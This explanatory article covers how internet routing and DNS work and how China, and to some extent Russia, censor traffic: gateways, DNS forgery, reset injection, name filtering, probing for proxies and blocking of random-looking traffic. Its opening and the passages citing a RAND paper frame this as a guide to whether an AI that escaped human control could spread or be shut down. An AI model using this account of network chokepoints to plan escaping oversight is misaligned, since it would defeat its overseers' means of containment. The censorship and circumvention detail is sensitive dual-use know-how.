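# National control of the internet in China and Russia, and what it implies for controlling AI on networks

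## How the internet runs without a central authority

The internet is a collection of close to 80,000 separately run networks whose operators carry one another's traffic in a common format. These operators include telephone companies, universities, banks, cloud companies and governments. Nobody owns the whole internet, and no office could switch it off. China and Russia have put great effort into controlling what passes over it, China almost from the start of public access and Russia mostly since 2019. Many of the internet's builders and admirers had concluded in the 1990s that no state could control this traffic.

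How far China and Russia have succeeded in controlling the internet matters for AI as well as censorship. People reach most AI services over the internet, and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, travel over it as ordinary files. An AI system that had escaped human control would need the internet to copy itself to new machines or to direct them. Whether anyone can keep AI within bounds on the internet therefore depends partly on whether anyone can control a network built without a centre.

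### One request, from Moscow to Frankfurt

Suppose someone in Moscow opens example.org on a phone, and the site sits on a server in Frankfurt. The phone first needs the site's numerical address, because the network's equipment does not work with names. The Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many servers, supplies it. The phone sends its query to a resolver, a lookup server that the phone's provider usually runs. If the resolver has no recent copy of the answer, it works down a hierarchy of servers. A root server returns the address of the servers for .org, one of those returns the address of the DNS server for example.org, and that server returns the site's address. The query often travels unencrypted, so the provider can read it. A provider that runs the resolver can also send back a false answer or none.

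The phone then cuts its request into packets, which are blocks of at most about 1,500 bytes, and labels each with the sender's and destination's addresses. Routers, the machines that join one link to another, handle each packet separately. A router reads the destination, looks it up in a table and passes the packet on, and it doesn't need to keep a record of the packet afterwards.

Autonomous systems, which are networks that one organisation runs under its own routing policy, fill in one another's routing tables through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The hosting company in Frankfurt announces to its neighbours that it can reach a certain block of addresses. Each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds itself to the path and passes it along, until the route reaches Moscow. As Huston (2026) explains in *BGP in 2025*, a router compares each new announcement with those it has stored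 from other neighbours, keeps the best path, and informs its own neighbours if the best path has changed. When a neighbour withdraws a route, the router uses the next best one it has stored. If it has none, it withdraws the route in turn. No central authority keeps a master copy of the table. Across about a thousand observation points, Huston found tables that differed by some 50,000 routes out of roughly a million.

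The packets cross several networks on the way to Frankfurt. Two networks may connect over a private link or at an internet exchange point, a site where many networks pass traffic directly to one another. The packets must leave Russia through a cable, either over land or under the sea. Each of these places has an owner and is in some country.

The last step is encryption. The phone and the server agree on keys, and after that the provider sees only scrambled contents. But a single server commonly hosts many sites at one address, and it needs the name of the requested site before it can present the right certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. The phone's opening message therefore usually carries the site's name unencrypted, in the server name field (SNI). A Moscow provider can still read that field, along with the destination address and the size and timing of the packets. Modern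 filters rely largely on this information.

### What the designers wanted

The ideas behind this design came from people with rather different aims. Paul Baran, an engineer at the American defence research institute RAND, wanted a network that would work after a nuclear attack. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred stations could keep communicating after an enemy had destroyed many of them. He measured survival as the share of all stations that were both undamaged and still connected to the largest surviving group. A star-shaped network fails as soon as its hub is destroyed. A grid does far better, and Baran found that it needs surprisingly few spare links. In simulated attacks on 324 stations, three or four times the minimum number of links kept nearly all the surviving stations connected, even under very heavy attack. Past a certain level of damage,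 however, the network broke up quickly and extra links helped little.

Baran proposed sending messages in standard blocks and letting each switch choose the next step by itself, so that an enemy would find no control point worth bombing. He wanted a network without a centre so that central command would survive an attack, not to escape governments. In an interview reposted as *Oral-History:Paul Baran* (2024), he explained that a country able to absorb a first strike and retaliate would make peace more stable and allow tighter control over nuclear weapons.

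The main goal of the engineers who built the internet was to join existing networks, beginning with the ARPANET, the Pentagon's research network, and a packet radio network. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists seven further goals in order of importance. The first was that communication should continue despite the loss of networks or routers. The rest were, in order, support for several types of service, support for many kinds of network, distributed management, cost-effectiveness, ease of attaching a machine, and accountability for the resources used. Clark attributed this order to the military setting and wrote that designers working mainly for commerce would have reversed it.

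In comments he added in 2013, Clark noted that security is not on the list and that his passage on survival does not suggest that failures might be malicious. *Towards attack tolerant networks*, a paper on network structure, repeats the familiar story that the internet was originally designed to withstand nuclear attack. This fairly describes Baran's plan, but Clark's account supports it only loosely. Although he mentions a hostile environment, the failures he worked through were ordinary.

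Two of the design choices Clark described are important for control. The first, which he called "fate-sharing", was to keep the record of a conversation on the machines at its ends. The routers between them hold nothing essential, so any number of routers can fail without destroying the conversation as long as some path remains. This also makes ordinary routers poorly suited to surveillance, and a state that wants to know who is reading what must add equipment built for the purpose. The second choice was to treat networks as boundaries of administrative control and join them without taking that control from their owners, so anyone who can command a network's owner can still control the network.

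*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gave a more general reason for keeping the middle of the network simple. Its example is copying a file from one computer to another. Even if the network checks every packet on every link, the file may arrive damaged, because a disk, a program or a router's memory can corrupt it between checks. This happened at MIT, where a faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system. Only the two end points can confirm that the file is correct, by comparing checksums (short numbers computed from the contents) after the transfer. Because they have to do this anyway, making the network perfectly reliable gains little beyond speed.

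"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" applies the same reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypts the data, users must trust it with the keys, and the data is exposed between the network and the program that uses it. The programs at the ends should therefore do the encryption themselves. The paper allows that encryption by the network can still make sense for stopping a misbehaving user from deliberately sending out information that should stay inside. The main argument covers functions that the people at the ends want. They don't want censorship and won't carry it out for the censor, so he has to act inside the network.

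### No off switch, but many chokepoints

The internet has no off switch and, with some qualifications, no single governing authority. It does have chokepoints, which are places that so much traffic passes through that whoever controls them can block or inspect it. People who call the internet uncontrollable usually treat these three separate issues as one and assume that it has no chokepoints either.

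Nobody can simply turn off the internet because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. Vermeer (2025), *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper that considers a global shutdown as an emergency measure, puts their number at approximately 200,000, which is too high. An automated report on RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list, which draws on a router in Japan, counted 79,532 on 17 October 2026. APNIC's *Weekly Global IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2025) counted 77,588 on 29 November 2025, the month of Vermeer's paper. These counts leave out networks that use only the newer of the internet's two address systems, but even with those included, the total could not have exceeded the 121,656 autonomous system numbers that the five regional address registries had assigned by 30 June 2026, according to their joint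 *Internet Number Resource Status Report* (NRO, 2026). That figure includes any numbers not in use.

The correction barely weakens Vermeer's argument, because 80,000 operators under scores of legal systems are far too many to command at once. The operators differ in importance, though, since only 11,176 of the networks in the October count carried traffic for others. The average route passed through 4.7 networks.

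Counts of the physical sites are less certain. Vermeer cites an Internet Society count of more than 1,500 active exchange points, and a count from the industry database PeeringDB of more than 1,000 with at least two connected networks. He also reports more than 600 undersea cables, active or planned, as of early 2025.

The internet still has some central coordination, because two sites cannot use the same name and two networks cannot use the same addresses. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, maintains the list of top-level domains such as .org and .ru. The regional registries hand out address blocks and autonomous system numbers. Neither ICANN nor the registries have full authority over the other. For example, the NRO NC, the council that oversees global policy on these numbers, is drafting a document that both the registries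 and ICANN will have to approve. Twelve organisations run the root servers, where resolvers find the list of top-level domains. There are nominally 13 root servers, but nearly 2,000 copies of them are running.

These bodies cannot order a provider to carry or drop a packet, remove a web page, or disconnect a country. Days after the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains and shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN refused, saying it had no power to impose sanctions. The main qualification is that nine of the twelve root-server operators, by Vermeer's count, have their headquarters in the United States, so a government that distrusts Washington will not find the arrangement neutral. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

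The internet has many chokepoints, even though it has no central authority. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Internet Censorship Methods* (Master and Spafford, 2026) gives Syria as the extreme case. The government controls the country's only autonomous system, so a single decision reaches the whole population. Iranians had months of blackout during the conflict with the United States in 2026. Accidents also expose chokepoints. On 7 July 2025, a fire at the Ramses Central telecommunications building in Cairo killed four people and disrupted phone and internet service in Egypt so badly that Huston could see the gap in the global routing table.

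Traffic is also concentrated internationally. A handful of exchange points, including those in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, carry a disproportionate share of it, and Vermeer reports that undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of traffic between continents. He also repeats a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic ran through data centres in one Virginia county. Nobody measures all internet traffic, so that estimate may be unreliable.

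Shutting down any one of these places would not shut down the internet worldwide. The Cairo fire, for example, did not cut off Brazil. But a government that wants to control its own population needs only the buildings, cables and companies within its reach. The difficulty depends on how many there are and who owns them. Master and Spafford use this to divide national censorship into centralised, where the state runs the infrastructure, as in China, and decentralised, where it must compel private providers, as in Russia and India.

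### Pakistan takes down YouTube, 2008

A failure in February 2008 shows how local control and global openness interact in the routing system. Pakistan's government ordered every provider in the country to block YouTube over a video it found offensive. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote the same day, in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), that the obvious way to do this is a filter rule that drops traffic to the site's addresses. Pakistan Telecom changed its routing instead.

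YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses to the world. A smaller block of 256 within it held all of the company's web and DNS servers, according to *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008). Pakistan Telecom apparently set up a route on its own network that discarded traffic for those 256 addresses. At that point, only people in Pakistan had lost access to YouTube.

*YouTube Hijacking*, a study by RIPE NCC, the internet registry for Europe and the Middle East, traces how the route then spread beyond Pakistan. Pakistan Telecom announced the smaller block to PCCW Global, a carrier that linked it to the rest of the world, and PCCW passed the announcement on. PCCW had not checked whether its customer had any right to the block, and the networks beyond it accepted the announcement from PCCW. Routers prefer the more specific of two routes, so they choose a route to 256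 addresses over one to the 1,024 that contain them, whoever announces it. From 18:47 UTC, YouTube traffic from around the world went to Pakistan and was lost.

YouTube used the same rule to recover its traffic. At 20:07 it began to announce the 256 addresses itself, and it later announced blocks of 128, which were more specific still. According to the timeline in CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, PCCW withdrew the false route and cut off Pakistan Telecom at 20:59. Refice's *YouTube Prefix Hijacking* puts the return to normal at 21:03, two and a quarter hours after the trouble began.

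Engineers at a few companies made the repair; no authority ordered it or could have. But one of those companies held a position in the network that let it spread the fault worldwide through carelessness and then end it by its own decision.

The registries have since begun to certify, with digital signatures, which autonomous system may announce which addresses. In the RIPE list's October 2026 report, about 55 percent of announced blocks had a valid certificate. A network that checks these certificates can reject an announcement like Pakistan Telecom's. But certification introduces a little of the central authority that routing had done without. Vermeer points out that someone who coerced a registry, or stole its keys, could use the system to forge routes or make genuine ones look invalid.

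### Robust yet fragile

Three years before the YouTube failure, John Doyle and colleagues published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on what they called the "robust yet fragile" nature of the internet. They were answering a well-known claim, made in 2000 by Réka Albert and colleagues, that the network of routers tolerates random faults but is vulnerable to targeted attack. *Towards attack tolerant networks* still takes this claim as its starting point. On this view, a few routers have an enormous number of links, and an attacker who disabled these hubs would break up the whole network.

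Doyle and colleagues disputed the idea that the routers with the most links form the internet's core. Hardware limits allow a router to handle many slow links or a few fast ones, but not many fast ones. Engineers therefore put the routers with the most links at the edge, where they combine customers' connections, and build the core from fast routers with few links each. The group compared model networks that had the same distribution of links per router but were wired differently. The network wired as engineers would wire it carried far more traffic than the one built around central hubs, and losing its best-connected routers cut off mainly the customers attached to them.

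The internet can withstand the loss of a machine or a cable, as its designers planned. If a router fails, its neighbours look for another path. The internet's weakness is its shared protocols, which rely on each part to give accurate information. A router that announces a false path, as happened in 2008, can cause equipment on the other side of the world to misdirect traffic, even when every machine is working properly. This suggests that a state can control the network more effectively by giving orders to the people who configure it than by destroying hardware.

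There are also fewer of those people to give orders to than one would expect from the count of 80,000 networks. Huston finds that average paths are getting shorter and the network is becoming more centralised. At the end of 2025, Amazon's main network alone announced 4.97 percent of all the older-style addresses in use on the public internet, second only to a network of the US Department of Defense. Large content companies now lay private fibre and undersea cables that bypass the public exchange points. Delivery companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai keep copies of other firms' sites close to users, so a visitor often connects to the delivery company instead of the site's own server.

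The Doyle paper studied how routers are connected. It does not show that the internet is safe from dependence on a single company, because one company may run thousands of well-placed machines from one set of instructions. In October 2025, a fault in the software that manages DNS records for an Amazon database service in Virginia took down many unrelated apps and sites for much of a day.

Concentration leaves a censor with fewer companies to pressure, but it also puts thousands of lawful sites behind the same addresses as the one he wants to block, so a crude filter blocks them all. This loss of lawful services that a filter cannot separate from its target is called collateral blocking.

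### The belief that the net routes around censorship

In 1993 *Time* magazine quoted John Gilmore, a programmer and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as saying, "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." Gilmore has said that he first had Usenet in mind. The description was accurate for Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each server passed messages to several others. If one server dropped a message because its owner disliked the subject, the message reached the next server by another path.

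The claim that the internet treats censorship as damage and routes around it does not hold for the internet as a whole. Under BGP, routers look for a new path when a neighbour withdraws a route or stops responding. A filter can leave the route in place, carry nearly all traffic, and discard only the packets that match a rule. BGP does not detect this as a fault, so routers do not look for another path. Users can still get past a filter, for instance with a VPN, an encrypted connection to a distant server that hides the final destination from the local network. But they have to do this themselves, and the state can act against the VPN in turn.

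In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in anger at a new American law against indecent material online. He told the governments of the world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." Barlow thought of the internet as a place without territory, but its cables, exchange points and provider offices were in physical places where governments could enforce their laws. Master and Spafford cite a later survey which found that 62 of 70 countries had used at least one method of internet censorship over a 20-year period.

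Since 1996, China had required all traffic to and from foreign networks to pass through a few state-run gateways. In a March 2000 speech in favour of opening trade with China, President Bill Clinton nonetheless compared the Chinese government's efforts to crack down on the internet to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall", suggesting that they would fail.

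## China routes its foreign links through a few state gateways, 1994 to 2010

When Clinton made that remark, the rules that would largely prove him wrong had been in force for four years. China had opened its first full internet connection in April 1994, a single 64-kilobit-per-second line that served a few research institutes. In January 1996 the State Council, China's cabinet, discussed draft rules on foreign links and called them "imperative". Officials would not show reporters the text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Tries to Filter Internet's Content*. Premier Li Peng issued the final version on 1 February.

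The State Council's *Provisional Management Regulations for the International Connection of Computer Information Networks* (February 1996) required ordinary users to connect through a local access network, which in turn had to connect through one of a few larger networks. Only these larger networks could exchange traffic with foreign ones, and they had to use the international lines of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. No one could build or use any other international line. That ministry, the Ministry of Electronic Industry, the State Education Commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran the larger networks, and any new one needed the State Council's approval. The police could disconnect violators and fine them up to 15,000 yuan, then about $1,800. Later that month the Ministry of Public Security gave internet users 30 days to register with the police, according to the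 Los Angeles Times' *China Orders Net Users to Register With Police*.

The decree banned the spread of state secrets, pornography and anything that disturbed public order, but it did not require a filter. It made later censorship easier because anyone who wanted to filter foreign traffic would have to equip only a few sites, all controlled by the state. China had only 620,000 internet users at its first official count, in October 1997, so the government had hardly any private foreign links to close in 1996. The rules are still law, most recently as the State Council's *Interim Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on International Networking* (2024). The companies that control the domestic backbone, the long-distance lines between regions, are all still state-owned, according to Batke and Edelson's *Censorship*.

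The filter came later, and its history is less clear. In 1998 the Ministry of Public Security began planning the Golden Shield, a programme to computerise police work and link police databases across the country. Writers often use that name for the border filter as well, as Farnan and Wright do in *A first look at Deep Packet Inspection employed by the Golden Shield*. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist who worked at China's national computer emergency centre, played a leading part in designing the filter, and many people call him the father of the Great Firewall. The government has not published the filter's specifications, so outsiders know it mostly from experiments.

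### Counting the chokepoints

Two research groups have measured how much more concentrated China's network is than Russia's. In 2011, Roberts, Larochelle and colleagues published *Mapping Local Internet Control*, a study from Harvard's Berkman Center. For each country, they looked for the smallest set of autonomous systems that connected at least 90 percent of its addresses, either directly or through customer networks. They called these systems the country's points of control.

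| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | 240.6 million | 30.5 million |
| Autonomous systems | 177 | 2,346 |
| Points of control | 3 | 19 |
| Addresses per point of control | 80.2 million | 1.6 million |
| Complexity score | 0.11 | 19.39 |

The complexity score concerns control over who gets online. A provider at the edge of the network knows its customers and can refuse them service, while a carrier in the middle sees only their traffic. The formula is C = (N / I) × Σ(Cₐ / I), where N is the number of autonomous systems, I is the number of addresses, and Cₐ is the number of addresses that autonomous system a connects, directly or through customers. The published scores are C multiplied by 100,000. The sum is the average number of domestic networks between an address and the outside world, including the address's own network. On the figures above, that average was about 1.5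 in China and 2.5 in Russia, so most of the gap between the two scores comes from Russia having about a hundred times as many networks per address.

In *Borders and Gateways*, Leyba, Edwards and colleagues (2019) simulated the route that traffic would probably follow between every pair of autonomous systems with one inside a country and one outside. They then calculated the share of these routes that passed through each network on the country's border. In January 2018 a single Chinese network lay on more than 80 percent of China's international routes, and two together lay on more than 90 percent. Russia's busiest border network lay on only about 10 percent, much like the busiest in the United States or Brazil. China's concentration had risen sharply since 2009, so the growth of its internet had not weakened the state's control of the border.

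Leyba and colleagues suspect that Russia's figure reflects how early its network took shape, before governments worried much about controlling data. Russia's network also looks complex by other measures. Douzet, Petiniaud and colleagues (2020) gave it 141 on a different scale of complexity, where a score below 1 means a network is easy to control from its edge. The Internet Society has counted more than 5,000 autonomous systems and 41 exchange points in Russia.

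All these numbers are rough. Roberts and Larochelle's undated earlier draft of the Berkman study, *Mapping Local Internet Control*, gave China 4 points of control, Russia 36 and the United Kingdom 78, but the published version gives the United Kingdom 13. The underlying data also missed more than 60 percent of peering links, through which two networks exchange only their own and their customers' traffic. Leyba and colleagues counted routes, not traffic, so a small college's network counts as much as that of a mobile operator with millions of customers. Their measure also leaves out cables, exchange points and the DNS. The contrast between China and Russia is large enough to hold despite these flaws, but small differences between countries probably mean little.

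The counts also don't measure how willing a government is to use its chokepoints. The draft Berkman study found no correlation between a country's points of control and whether it filtered the internet, but Leyba and colleagues found that countries with stronger chokepoints tended to score worse on Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom. Russia was an exception, with a poor rating despite fairly open borders on their measure.

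The effort of giving orders doesn't explain much either. Roberts and colleagues observe that a few dozen phone calls are hardly more trouble for a state than three. They think the difficulty is political, because more networks mean more owners with their own interests. Egypt had only three points of control when its government shut down the internet in early 2011, yet one provider, Noor Group, which served the Egyptian stock exchange, stayed connected for four more days. Either Noor was strong enough to refuse the order or the government was afraid to give it.

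### Addresses, names and words

By 2006, China's gateways filtered traffic by the destination address of a packet, the name in a DNS query, and the words in the traffic.

Blocking by address is the simplest method. The authorities load a list of addresses into the routers, which discard every packet bound for one of them, so the user's browser never gets a reply. Ordinary routers already have this feature, so it costs little, and Pakistan Telecom did much the same to YouTube before its route leaked abroad. But someone has to update the list whenever a site moves, and blocking one site also blocks any others that share its address. *Ignoring the Great Firewall of China*, a 2006 University of Cambridge paper by Clayton, Murdoch and Watson, cites a survey in which 69.8 percent of .com, .org and .net sites shared an address with at least 50 others.

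Forging DNS answers avoids that problem, because the filter acts on the name before the user's computer has an address to contact. China has done this since at least 2002, according to *Odd behaviour on one node in I root-server* (Arends, 2010). The equipment sits beside the cable and receives a copy of the traffic. If a DNS query contains a name on the filter's list, the equipment sends back an answer that appears to come from the DNS server but contains a wrong address. It cannot stop the real answer, but it is much closer to the user than a server abroad, so the forged answer usually arrives first and the user's computer ignores the later one.

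Resolvers then store the false address and return it to later users who request the same domain. Batke and Edelson cite a 2014 study of about 150,000 resolvers in China, of which more than 99.85 percent gave forged answers. The method blocks a whole domain at once, so readers in China cannot open any page on the *New York Times* site, including its recipes. It can also block unrelated domains whose names resemble a banned one. A rule against torproject.com, for instance, also blocked mentorproject.com, which ends in the same letters. Researchers found tens of thousands of such errors in 2020. By 2024 the censors had corrected them, and the system was blocking nearly 1.1 million names.

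To block a single page, a filter has to read the request for it. Some countries, including Saudi Arabia and Burma, sent web traffic through proxies, machines that fetch pages for users and can refuse requests. Proxies are precise, but Clayton and colleagues judged them extremely expensive for a large country's traffic. China again used equipment that read a copy of the traffic, this time to forge the message that ends a connection.

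A web page travels over a connection between two computers, and either one can end the connection at once by sending a packet marked "reset". When the Chinese equipment found a banned word, it sent each computer resets that appeared to come from the other.

Clayton and colleagues tested this in May 2006 with a web server in China and several machines in Cambridge. The filter treated traffic in both directions alike, so they could send every request from England and avoid the risk of breaking Chinese law. They recorded the packets at both ends. A request for a plain page went through normally, but a later request containing "falun", from the name of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, immediately triggered three resets.

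The resets carried the web server's address, but a counter in each packet indicated that they came from somewhere else. Every router that handles a packet lowers this counter by one. The server's own packets reached Cambridge with the counter at 39, and the resets with it at 47. If both had started from the same number, the resets came from a point eight routers nearer to Cambridge. Clayton and colleagues traced that point to the second router inside the network of the Chinese carrier China Netcom, just after the American carrier Sprint handed over the traffic. The resets that reached the Chinese server seemed to come from a different distance, which the researchers could not explain.

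The banned request had gone through untouched, and part of the page reached Cambridge after the resets had closed the connection. The filter worked only because ordinary computers act on a reset. A computer accepts a reset only if its sequence number, which marks a position in the stream of data, fits. The filter's designers had evidently allowed for delays by giving the three resets different numbers, so that at least one was likely to fit even if several packets had got through first.

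After a banned request, the filter also reset every new web connection between the same two machines, even harmless ones. The blocks lasted from a few minutes to most of an hour, averaging about 20 minutes. Clayton and colleagues warned that an attacker could trigger them deliberately to cut off other people's machines.

They then tested one server in each of nine Chinese networks that carried traffic across the border, and eight behaved the same way. Triggering the filter in one network did not affect traffic through another. The devices apparently checked packets one at a time and shared no record of earlier traffic. The group inferred that separate machines were attached to the border routers, though they called this model speculative.

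Filtering was patchy in those years. In slides for a talk on their chokepoint study, Leyba and colleagues cited a 2007 finding that about 28 percent of the Chinese machines probed could be reached along unfiltered routes. They put such failures nearer 1 percent by 2019. Filtering equipment still misses some traffic when it is busy. Batke and Edelson (2025) report in *The Locknet* that between 3 and 25 percent of sensitive traffic gets through even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. They argue that the censors accept this because stopping most unwanted material takes far fewer resources than stopping all of it. If so, getting a banned word through in an experiment does not show that the system is failing at its purpose.

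### Forged answers reach other countries

China's DNS filter forges an answer to any matching query that passes through it, whoever sent it. Foreign users began to notice in March 2010. Netnod, a Swedish organisation, runs the I root, one of the DNS root servers, as copies that share one address. Each query goes to whichever copy has the preferred route. The copy in Beijing became visible to networks outside China on 3 March, according to CircleID's *Accidentally Importing Censorship* (2010).

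On 24 March 2010, Mauricio Vergara, who administered the DNS for Chile's .cl domain, told other operators that the DNS root was sometimes returning false addresses for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube instead of a referral to the .com servers. NIC Chile's *Anomalous behavior of the DNS on March 24th, 2010* (2010) credits engineers at VTR, a Chilean provider, with discovering the problem. In his message, reproduced in Madory's *Accidentally Importing Censorship*, Vergara confirmed it from three places in Chile and one in California.

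Kurt Erik Lindqvist of Netnod said that, as far as Netnod could tell, none of its servers had ever answered incorrectly. This is consistent with what the Chileans saw. Resolvers at that time normally sent the full name they were looking up to every server they asked, including the root. A query to Beijing therefore contained the word "facebook" when it passed through the filter, which could answer before the server did.

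Netnod stopped announcing the Beijing copy to foreign networks. The harm was probably small, because resolvers could query 12 other root servers. In June the monitoring company Renesys reported a second episode. That case is less certain, because Lindqvist (2010), in *Please report issues with i.root-servers.net*, replied that he had asked for Renesys's data and had not yet received it.

Moving one server did not solve the wider problem. In *The Collateral Damage of Internet Censorship by DNS Injection* (2012), anonymous researchers found 39 Chinese autonomous systems that forged answers even to queries only passing through China. They tested 43,000 resolvers outside China and found that 26 percent, in 109 countries, might suffer some damage. Most of it arose on the way to the servers for top-level domains, not to root servers in China. *DNS injection can pollute the entire Internet* (2012)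 notes that Germany's .de was among the affected domains. A user in a third country could thus lose a German site because a query passed through China. A summary by Lantern, which makes software for reaching blocked sites, puts the share of affected resolvers at 88 percent in Iran and 79 percent in South Korea.

In a separate measurement, Wander tested 245,000 resolvers outside China and got a much lower figure, with 15,000 (6 percent) affected. The samples differ and routes change, so the true extent in those years is uncertain, but even the lower figure means that thousands of resolvers gave some foreign users China's false answers. Citizen Lab's *GFWatch* (2021) still found forged records for 77,000 domains in public resolvers, including those of Google and Cloudflare.

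Unlike Pakistan's false route of 2008, China's forged DNS answers come from equipment working as intended, and foreign operators can only steer their queries elsewhere. More recently, China has begun using its DNS filter deliberately to keep people abroad from reaching some sites inside China, including the website of the government office that licenses websites.

### Xinjiang goes offline, 2009 to 2010

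State ownership of the domestic backbone also allowed the government to isolate part of the country. On 5 July 2009 violence broke out between Uyghurs and Han Chinese in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, a far-western region of more than 20 million people. Officials put the deaths at 197. The government cut the region's internet off from the rest of China and the world, and did not fully restore it until May 2010. No state had previously kept so large a region off the ordinary internet for so long.

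People in Xinjiang lost access to foreign sites and almost all Chinese ones. They could not open their email, because most of the companies that ran it were outside the region, and they could not reach even central government sites hosted elsewhere. Most people could still open officially sanctioned sites belonging to the regional and local governments, so the state had in effect replaced its blocklist with an approved list. The authorities also suspended text messages and international calls until January 2010.

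Roberts and colleagues could not map an individual region's connections, so they could only infer that China's simple national network had made it easy to cut off Xinjiang. The usual filtering at the national border would not have been enough, because most of the traffic that the government stopped was between Xinjiang and other parts of China.

The financial cost is hard to separate from that of the violence and the world recession, but the practical losses are clearer. A trader in Ürümqi could not email a customer in Shanghai or look up a supplier's website, and some business owners travelled to the neighbouring province of Gansu to get online. The government accepted these losses for ten months in a poor region far from China's main commercial centres.

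## China extends its filter to encrypted traffic, 2011 to 2026

The government relied on the filter at its gateways for everyday censorship, but during the 2010s encryption hid most of what the filter had been able to read. The equipment that Clayton and colleagues tested in 2006 searched unencrypted web pages for words such as "falun". Websites then moved to HTTPS, which encrypts pages with a protocol called TLS. Many people in China also began to send their traffic through encrypted proxies abroad, which hid even the address of the site they wanted.

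The authorities have added equipment that classifies connections by what encryption leaves visible, but they have not broken the encryption itself. Each addition has used more computing power or blocked some lawful traffic.

### Reading the site's name

HTTPS usually leaves the server name in the opening message readable, so the filter checks that name against a blocklist. If the name is listed, the filter sends forged resets to both computers, as it did for banned words, and keeps obstructing connections between them for about three minutes.

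Researchers can test this without visiting a banned site. For *A Wall Behind A Wall* (2025), Wu, Zohaib and colleagues rented servers in pairs. One server sent opening messages containing chosen names, and the other accepted connections but never sent any data back. Neither could send a reset, so any reset had to come from equipment between them. On 10 July 2024 they tried 10,000 of the world's most popular domain names. The national filter blocked about 479 when the connection started inside China, but only 411 when it started abroad. Google.com, nyt.com and docker.com were among the names blocked only on connections from inside China. Many earlier studies tested the filter from abroad and would have missed these.

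Blocking by name does less collateral damage than blocking a shared address, but some rules are carelessly written. Wu and colleagues worked out the rules by adding letters before and after each blocked name and checking whether the result was still blocked. About 3.8 percent of the national filter's rules had no end marker, so such a rule against example.co would also block example.com. Another 1.3 percent matched any name that ended in the same letters, a mistake that had once blocked mentorproject.com.

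A TLS extension can also encrypt the server name field. By August 2020, China was blocking connections that used an early version of the extension, whatever site they were going to.

### Probing suspected proxies

The server name field is little help against a proxy, because any name it shows is not that of the site the user wants. The censor has to find the proxy itself. Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that hides who is communicating with whom, was an early target. Tor publishes a list of its relays, so a censor can download it and block every address. Tor's operators therefore began to keep some relays, known as bridges, off the list and to give out their addresses a few at a time.

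Censors could still recognise Tor's software because it offered an unusual set of encryption methods when it opened a TLS connection. In 2012, Tor's developers added a layer that made the whole exchange look like random bytes. The first version, obfs2, had a flaw that let an observer decrypt the opening bytes and recognise it. The second, obfs3, lacked this flaw, so a censor watching the traffic could suspect a bridge but not be sure.

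The censor uses active probing to test whether a server is a bridge. When its equipment notices a suspicious connection from China to a foreign server, other computers under its control connect to the same server and try to start a session in the suspected protocol. If the server answers as a bridge would, the censor blocks its address and port, the number that tells a machine which program should receive a packet. This method should block few unrelated servers, because an ordinary web server won't answer as a bridge would.

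The first signs came in 2011, when the operator of a foreign server found random-looking messages from Chinese addresses in its login records. Each followed a genuine login from a different Chinese address. A year later, a researcher investigating reports that China was blocking Tor bridges within minutes of their first use found that Tor's distinctive set of encryption methods triggered the probes.

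*Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues, 2015) studied the system with decoys. The researchers placed six Tor clients inside China, three on the carrier China Unicom and three on the national academic network, and gave each its own bridge in Amazon's cloud, at an address nobody else knew. Two bridges used plain Tor, two obfs2 and two obfs3. Nine more bridges, which no machine in China ever contacted, served as a control group to separate the censor's probes from the background scanning that every server receives.

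In a second experiment, they redirected about 600 ports on a server in France to a single bridge. The filter blocks each port separately, so the server looked to it like about 600 servers. They connected to each port in turn from China, which drew 622 probing connections within 20 hours. One of the researchers also had years of records from a server that hosted a bridge. It was first probed in January 2013 and had since received dozens of probes a day on average, nearly all from Chinese addresses. The group concluded that the sensors that triggered the probes were probably separate from the main filter.

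Probing depends on the server replying to unknown clients. Developers of later tools made their servers ignore anyone whose first message did not prove they knew a secret. China extended its probing to Shadowsocks, a popular proxy protocol, in May 2019, but by September 2020 servers with such defences were working again.

### Blocking what looks random

They worked until 6 November 2021, two days before a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, when users in China reported that their Shadowsocks servers had stopped responding, along with servers that used a similar protocol, VMess. Both protocols encrypt everything from the first byte, which leaves no fixed pattern for a filter to match. The censor had started blocking traffic because it looked random.

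Wu, Sippe and colleagues, in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, worked out the rule, which relies on exemptions. The filter examines the first packet of data that the user's computer sends, and lets the connection continue if at least one of these statements is true:

- The bytes contain, on average, no more than 3.4 or no fewer than 4.6 bits set to 1.
- The first six bytes are printable characters, meaning unaccented letters, digits, punctuation and spaces.
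- More than half of the bytes are printable.
- More than 20 printable bytes come in a row.
- The packet begins like a TLS connection or an unencrypted web request.

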